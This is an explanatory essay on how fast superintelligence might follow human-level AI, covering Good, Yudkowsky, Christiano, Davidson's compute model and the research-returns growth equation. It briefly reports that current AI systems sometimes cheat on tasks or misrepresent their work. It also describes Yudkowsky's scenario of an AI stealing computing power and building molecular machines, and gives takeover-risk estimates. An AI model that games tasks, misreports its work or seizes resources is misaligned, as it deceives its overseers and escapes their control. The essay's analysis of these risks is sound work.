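# How soon superintelligence could follow human-level AI, and how a powerful actor could misuse AI before then

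## What superintelligence means and why it might come quickly

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, is AI that could do essentially all cognitive work as well as human professionals. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, and forecasts of its length range from a few months to many years. The length matters because governments, companies and researchers would have about that long to notice problems and respond to them.

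People who ask how soon superintelligence will come tend to combine three questions: when AGI will arrive, how long superintelligence will take after that, and how soon either will change the world outside the laboratory. One of these steps could be fast even if another is slow. For example, someone could expect AGI only in the 2040s but think superintelligence would follow within a year, because by then there would be so many chips to run it on. Another person could expect both by 2030 but doubt that hospitals or building sites would look very different in 2035.

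### Where the clock starts and stops

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes some of a plumber's work and nearly all office work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines AGI slightly differently, as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

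The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly drops the word AGI in favour of narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can run AI research alone and makes the human researchers there obsolete. For superintelligence the group offers something like a ruler. In nearly every kind of cognitive work, the AI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 150, superintelligence would start at 250. (Nobody has such a scale for most kinds of work, so the definition is more exact on paper than it could be in practice.)

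The wording of a definition can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that asked about two milestones many readers would consider much the same. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

Takeoff forecasts also depend on how the start and end points are defined. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. His median estimate is about three years. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which begins about where Davidson's period ends. Davidson guesses that this later period would last less than a year. The same author,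 using the same assumptions, can therefore give either estimate for takeoff, depending on the definition.

Changing only the starting point also changes the measured length of takeoff. The AI Futures Project forecasts the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts takeoff from the Superhuman AI Researcher instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the Automated Coder arrived in January 2029, the Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2031 and superintelligence in January 2032. The same AI progress would then count as a three-year takeoff by the AI Futures Project's definition and a one-year takeoff by METR's.

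AI's effects on the wider world could run ahead of progress in the laboratory or lag behind it. Davidson estimates that AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. That would be an enormous change before AGI arrived. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of regulatory delay. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

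MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that slow experiments in some fields would not hold overall progress to the pace of the slowest field, because overall progress is an average, and that with so much more thinking available, people would design each experiment far better. This seems right about the average but is less reassuring about any given field, since faster mathematics does little for a patient waiting for a drug trial to end.

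### Good's argument

The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
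3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Since humans designed the ultraintelligent machine itself, that includes machines better than itself.
4. Each new machine is in turn a better designer than the one before, and can repeat the step.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and humans would never need to invent anything again.

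Good attached to the last point the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Many later quotations leave this condition out, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes it in full.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition implicit. The argument is also weakest at this step, since each machine could improve on the last by less and less. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the photocopier as a warning. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including the researchers at Xerox who were working on the next photocopier. This was the kind of feedback loop Good had in mind, but it died out almost at once. Whether AI would do better depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it adds to the next, which the growth equation that economists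 have borrowed for AI makes exact. Good's premises specify neither, so they allow for an explosion but don't establish whether it would take months or decades.

AI that is skilled at AI research would be enough to start the loop, so the argument does not need Good's stronger condition that a machine surpass every human at everything. Chan and colleagues therefore define an intelligence explosion by its effect on the pace of progress, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

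Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. That was wrong, but it was a mistake about the date of arrival, and the five steps are about what happens afterwards. (The guess that the machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better.)

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could take over each kind of work that goes into making better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and code that go into the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more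 factories and mine the raw materials.

Software has the shortest delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after the main training run take much less time. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but factories then need time to print enough of them to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, which suggests that printing as many chips as already exist would take roughly a year. Building a new chip factory takes years.

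AI will probably take over software research first as well. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on specialists at other companies, who pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and its experiments are physical, so an AI in training gets slower feedback. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress. Chan and colleagues say software is also worth watching because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost as soon as it exists.

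The software loop could bring superintelligence most suddenly, but Davidson and colleagues give it only about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. They put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Most forecasters combine gains in software and hardware using effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it. Suppose a company trains a new model with four times as much computation as its last one, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third of the computation for the same performance. The new training run has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one. If the company cannot get any more chips, but AI does the research and finds two successive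 threefold savings, effective compute still rises 3 × 3 = 9 times. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, data and code in this way, without more or better chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

The real figures are close to the example. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that training computation had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 and efficiency about 3-fold a year, for a combined growth of more than 10-fold a year. The 4.5 figure is less certain for recent years, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years apart, gives a sense of what such growth can do. GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that mostly meant nothing, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about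 science and law.

Greater efficiency also lets a company run more copies of an AI on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, if running costs are similar to today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on its computing power. Leading companies now employ thousands. The case for a fast takeoff depends largely on this increase and on the copies then improving themselves.

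However, effective compute measures what goes into AI, and a twelvefold increase does not make an AI twelve times as intelligent. Davidson's framework also assumes that some amount of computation, perhaps a vast amount, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, so every later idea only reduces the amount needed. If AGI needs an idea that no amount of computation can replace, forecasts based on effective compute will be too early.

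### AI in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is among the strongest models open to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Models like this increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while in 2023 they could manage only tasks of a few seconds. In March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work by itself, with people supervising only from a distance, and by August it did 26%. That share does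 not show how much AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, which METR measured inside Anthropic in 2026. The systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Even these models fall short of superintelligence, because they do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

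A powerful person or organisation could do great harm with AI before superintelligence exists. Heads of state, generals and company leaders have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or tell someone about it. AI that can do those people's jobs makes their consent less necessary. Such AI has to be competent, obedient and available in large numbers, which is a much lower requirement than beating the best humans at everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by humans who control superintelligence among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, but people could also seize power earlier, with less capable AI. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which AI makes it possible for one person or a small group to seize power illegitimately. The research group Forethought published a study of such coups in 2025. The timing is uncertain here too. Chan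 and colleagues expect the automation of key state functions to reduce the human support needed to seize power, but only "in the longer run", and they add that checks on power could survive if similar AI becomes widely available. Until then, a leader with early or secret access to the best models would have an advantage.

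## Early forecasts from Yudkowsky, Christiano and Davidson

Good's argument left open how much each round of improvement would add to the next, and for decades almost nobody tried to work it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns an AI would get on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its thinking to find better ways to think.

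### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky began with a simpler process, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to watch it climb and shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

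So the speed depends on the delay in each round as well as the return. This is why it matters whether an AI can improve itself through software alone or has to wait for someone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky sketched a case for each range of k. If k is well below 1, self-improvement soon stalls. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance, so gains may grow only with the logarithm of effort. Suppose an AI puts in a million units of thinking and gets back six, the base-10 logarithm of a million. If it adds those six to its effort, the 1,000,006 units return about 6.000003, so the first gain barely increases the next one.

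If k is slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have long reinvested their discoveries and got steady exponential growth. No single AI matters much beside billions of people, and growth picks up gradually as AI gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. (Even Hanson expected the world economy to end up doubling every month to every year, so "gradually" is relative.)

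Yudkowsky defended the case where k is far above 1, and gave two main reasons. First, if each gain in intelligence took exponentially more work, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Second, farming, science and computers all brought humans large returns, but nobody could use those returns to get a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be much steeper than ours has been.

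The evolutionary argument is fairly weak because millions of years of natural selection are a poor measure of research effort. Yudkowsky himself called this version of it "incredibly oversimplified". In a short summary of the paper, he read the growth of hominid brains as a sign that larger brains had become more worth having, presumably because their wiring had improved, and warned against taking it as a direct measure of how much intelligence extra brain size adds. The argument from reinvestment is better. It gives a reason to expect faster growth than humans have managed, but it can't establish how much faster, because research may get harder as the AI gets smarter.

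In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. By the time these quick gains run out, it is smart enough to predict protein structures. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and uses the proteins to build molecular machines.

Things have gone differently so far. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system that could do little else, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. General AI improved because companies employed thousands of people and spent enormous sums on chips, and no single system has pulled away from the rest by rewriting itself. However, AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI, and people can now use data to partly answer Yudkowsky's question about returns.

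### A doubling in four years before a doubling in one

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a more continuous takeoff in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expected people to build and use very powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI. For instance, the very powerful AI might raise economic growth to 50% a year some years before better AI raised it to 100%.

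Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which no large country has kept up for long. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Christiano also thought that if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, a slow takeoff means AI transforms the world sooner, because weaker systems arrive first and already matter a great deal. Yudkowsky later objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well.

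Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, traced the disagreement to what happens before powerful AGI. He thought weaker AI would already have radically changed the world by then, and that his opponents must believe something makes weaker AI much less useful. One possible reason to believe this is that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have vastly better technology, which suggests that a modest improvement can bring a sudden jump. Christiano replied that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology at all, so easy improvements could go unused for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would probably find such improvements one at a time.

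In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI could go from obscurity to overwhelming power while the economy around it looks ordinary. Christiano denied that this was likely and predicted several years of economic upheaval first, which Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't require. Their predictions would differ clearly only near the end, though, as an example based on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose human output stays at 100, AI can replace people perfectly, and AI output triples every year.

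| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This barely counts as a slow takeoff, even though growth was still 7% three years before the end. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would come as AI output rose from 12.5 to 125. Total output would have risen by only about an eighth in the four years before, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. Under these assumptions, the dispute is only about whether AI output grows by more or less than about three times a year.

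World output has kept growing at ordinary rates since 2018, with no sign yet of the four-year doubling. Christiano could still be right, because output could still double over four years before it first doubles in one. But the ordinary growth so far makes it less likely that economic growth will provide years of warning. Output is also a late indicator, because an AI could become able to overpower a government while the growth figures still looked normal.

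Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suggests a different measure of takeoff speed in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026). It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but expect this number to stay low. People therefore still disagree about takeoff speed, though they disagree much less about whether AGI is near.

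### Estimating takeoff from computing power

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano gave a way to calculate how long takeoff would last. The first step towards one came in 2020, when Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report that tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She used biology to guess how much computation its training would take. One of her biological "anchors" was the computation a human brain does while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations. Another was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. The estimates in between varied enormously, so Cotra spread her probabilities over many of them and left some for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough.

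She then combined that distribution with two trends. Better algorithms would steadily lower the amount of computation needed, while better chips and bigger budgets would steadily raise the amount available. AI would arrive once the amount available reached the amount needed, with a median date around the middle of the century. The weakest part of the forecast was the comparison with biology, because evolution and machine learning work so differently that an anchor could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

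Tom Davidson built on this for Open Philanthropy in 2023 and made two large changes. In his model, spending on research, and therefore progress, speeds up as AGI comes closer, and AI begins to do some of the research before it can do all of it. With the same distribution of training requirements, these changes and a few smaller ones moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's own median estimate was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run he mentions had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so by that estimate AGI required about 330 billion times as much effective compute. To estimate the length of takeoff, he needed only the last part of this increase, from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess for that part was a 10,000-fold increase, and he considered anything from tenfold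 to 100-million-fold plausible.

The evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human tasks even if evolution had shaped them for it. Human brains are about three times larger, which corresponds to only about ten times as much training computation, since a larger model also needs more data. That suggests a small gap. But machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, mostly farm work, without coming close to doing the rest. AI might likewise take over many tasks that suit it and then be unable to do the others for years. Davidson acknowledges in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the chimpanzee comparison misses this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

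The speed of crossing the gap depends on three things, which multiply:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson estimated that if only human investment drove growth in effective compute, it would grow about fivefold a year at first. Growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year once a single training run used so many of the world's AI chips that its share could hardly rise further. At the average rate of a little over threefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase needed for takeoff would take about eight years.

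A fuller economic model with more bottlenecks raised the estimate from eight years to about 12. When Davidson added AI automation of research to the model, the estimate fell to about five. Some of this effect comes from researchers concentrating on the work AI can't yet do. If AI takes over a fifth of a laboratory's work, the same researchers can concentrate on the rest and finish about 1.25 times as fast. If it takes over two fifths, they finish about 1.7 times as fast. Davidson put these speedups slightly higher, at 1.3 and 1.8. Each speedup brings the next piece of automation sooner, which shortens the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

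Finally, he ran the model many times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median fell from five years to about three, partly because a low requirement for AGI rules out a large gap and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Most runs gave between about one and eleven years.

Davidson used his judgement to adjust these results, because the model leaves out sudden breakthroughs as well as delays in training and deploying AI. His probabilities, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, were as follows:

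| Length of takeoff | Main estimate (requirement around 10³⁶) | If the requirement were around 10³¹ | Main estimate, counting only AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | | |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Davidson's 10³¹ figures assume that AGI needs about 100,000 times less computation than he thought, though people sometimes quote them as his forecast. A lower requirement shortens takeoff for two reasons. The gap shrinks too, because it cannot be larger than the whole distance to AGI. A company that reaches the gap early is also still using a small share of the world's chips, so it can cross much of the gap by buying or renting more.

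The estimates in the last column are slower because they are measured from an earlier point. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it can probably do much more than 20% of AI research.

Davidson also made a separate, rougher guess that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. This assumes that people don't choose to go slower, though he said they definitely should. He reasoned that AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If progress sped up in proportion, efficiency would double about every five weeks and grow about a thousandfold in a year.

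Progress would probably not rise in proportion to research labour. Davidson notes elsewhere that doubling the number of researchers gives less than double the progress, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Ideas also tend to get harder to find, and whether the extra labour makes up for that depends on the returns to research effort. Still, the estimate of superintelligence within a year would hold even if the gain fell considerably short of a thousandfold.

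### What later data do to Davidson's model

Both main inputs have since grown faster than Davidson assumed. The growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 together imply that effective compute was growing about 13.5-fold a year, while Davidson expected human investment to increase it fivefold a year at the start of takeoff. Software efficiency was doubling in less than eight months, compared with the roughly one year he had assumed.

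A rough calculation shows how this changes the date of AGI. It starts in January 2023 from the training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations and leaves out any acceleration by AI. Effective compute reaches Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ in 2039 if it grows fivefold a year, and in early 2033 if it grows 13.5-fold. With a requirement of 10³¹, the faster growth would reach AGI in late 2028. The calculation is too simple to use as a forecast, since nobody can keep multiplying the world's supply of chips at that rate indefinitely. But it shows how much the date depends on the inputs, and that the training requirement, the least certain number in the model, still matters most.

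Davidson thought in 2023 that AGI was unlikely by 2030. Most other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress in the period that followed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. More cautious forecasts have therefore not been more accurate lately, but 18 months is a short test, and forecasts that were too slow in one period could be too fast in the next.

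Davidson's framework has probably held up best on the order of events. He expected AI to automate AI research before the general economy, and by August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely by itself. If that corresponds to his 20% mark for AI research tasks, the period in the last column of the table may have begun in the summer of 2026. His estimates would then imply about a 30% chance that AI could do all of AI research by the summer of 2029. The comparison is loose because the share of work AI does at one company differs from the share of tasks it could readily take over across the field. The work that goes to AI first may also be the easiest to hand over.

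### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano now thinks very rapid progress may be close. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He also put the risk that AI takes over within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if companies race ahead without precautions.

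His main reason is the loop that Good described. He says that companies are increasingly automating AI development, which rapidly increases both the quality and the quantity of the labour going into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic.

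Those findings influenced other forecasters too. Cotra's median in 2020 was decades away, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward in the same month, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but thinks some people are overreacting by treating it as the expected outcome. Christiano's estimate is consistent with Mowshowitz's view, since it gives a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year.

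The new forecast is compatible with much of what Christiano wrote in 2018. Progress can be continuous and still very fast, and the forecast doesn't depend on one laboratory finding a secret that puts it far ahead of the others. Christiano had also, at one point, put the chance of a slow takeoff at only about 70%. The forecast is harder to reconcile with his expectation that weaker AI would transform the economy first. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, economic output would have been growing normally until then, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described. Output could still double over four years before it first doubled in one year, as Christiano expected, if factories and power stations took long enough to build, but superintelligence would be driving that four-year doubling.

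Christiano thinks developers can change the timing. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its methods and carry on. He concedes that few people share this view.

Christiano does not expect progress to slow by itself soon. In a lecture in Toronto six days before the interview came out, he said there was no evidence of a slowdown coming in the next four years and that another ten years of progress was reasonably likely. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that he considered AI's advances in mathematics during October greater than those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning saw the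 same. He thinks the two fields are alike in many ways, and AI companies have far more reason to automate their own research than to prove theorems. But he admitted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. A mathematician can check a proof with little computing power, while a researcher may need thousands of chips to test a new training method. If such experiments limit how fast AI research moves, October's advances in mathematics are weak evidence that it could speed up as much.

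## The growth equation for AI that improves AI

When AI does the research that improves AI, better AI gets more research done, but the easiest improvements run out. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its owners know how to run two such AIs on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

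Now suppose the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. In practice, something would break the pattern before software became infinitely good. But progress accelerates as long as each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the last.

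### Deriving the equation

Most models of this process use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The two Greek exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns to research.

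λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast.

β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter. If the number of researchers never changed, progress would keep slowing.

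AI changes this because software efficiency also determines how many AI researchers there are. If AI does all the research and the company has a fixed amount of computing power C, then L = C × A. A twofold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. (Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same idea in 1985.) Putting C × A in place of L gives:

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

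Whether growth speeds up or slows down as A rises therefore depends on whether λ or β is larger. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 through extra labour and by 0.76 because new ideas are harder to find, for a net increase of about 15%. If β were larger than λ, each doubling would lower the growth rate.

Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is useful because researchers can estimate it from the years when humans did nearly all the research. If staff and efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A, or g would change. So r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that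 of research labour.

Here r always means λ/β, the returns to research effort, but Ord uses r for the exponent of A in the formula for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. The two are equal when β is 1.

### A worked example

Write m for λ − β. Each 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by m%, and A is itself growing at the rate g, so the growth rate rises at the rate m × g. Solving this gives the pace at any later time t, starting from an initial growth rate g₀:

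g(t) = g₀ / (1 − m × g₀ × t)

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over all the research. Then m = 0.2 and g₀ = ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.39 per year. The growth rate doubles after 1.8 years and reaches ten times its starting value after about 3.2 years. After 3.6 years the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinite growth.

The next table shows the factor by which A has grown in this case and in two others where ideas get harder to find more quickly. All three cases start at the same pace and have λ = 0.6.

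| Years | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 57 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| 3.25 | about 100,000 | 90 | 25 |

The three cases look similar for the first year, then separate quickly. By the time progress in the accelerating case is ten times as fast as at the start, progress in the slowing case has lost almost half its speed. A company might therefore have trouble telling early on, from its own progress, which case it was in.

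The accelerating case also requires large software improvements. For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to rise 10^(1/0.2) = 100,000-fold while λ and β stay the same. That is roughly how much the training efficiency of language models improved from 2012 to 2023, if it doubled every eight months as Eth and Davidson report. Researchers would have to achieve that much improvement again on fixed hardware, with ideas getting harder to find no faster than before.

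r determines whether progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine how quickly. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but m would be only 0.1. The tenfold pace would then take 6.5 years and a ten-billion-fold rise in efficiency. Much of the literature concentrates on r, although a forecast of dates needs λ just as much.

### Estimates of r

The best early data come from computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI compared the training efficiency of image recognition systems from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers publishing in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's estimates for some less relevant fields, which Eth and Davidson also collected, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Puzzle solvers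 and chess programs had little to do with modern AI, and the reinforcement learning figure measured how much data a system needed, not how much computation.

Eth and Davidson thought these numbers left out important gains. AI companies also improve models after the main training run, and better software can give AI new abilities as well as make old ones cheaper. They guessed that each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty".

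They illustrated r by ignoring duplicated effort and assuming that the first doubling after full automation took a month. With r = 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r = 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even at this slowing pace, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which they considered roughly comparable to the present yearly improvement from software and chips together. So if r were below 1, progress would not keep accelerating, but the first year could still be dangerous.

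Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the same 1.4 and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
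| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with fresh easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6. The final figure is uncertain because several steps multiply or divide r by a guess, and one guess that was 20% too generous would be enough to bring the result below 1. Using the same inputs, an optimist could stop at 4, and a sceptic could make the downward adjustments a little larger.

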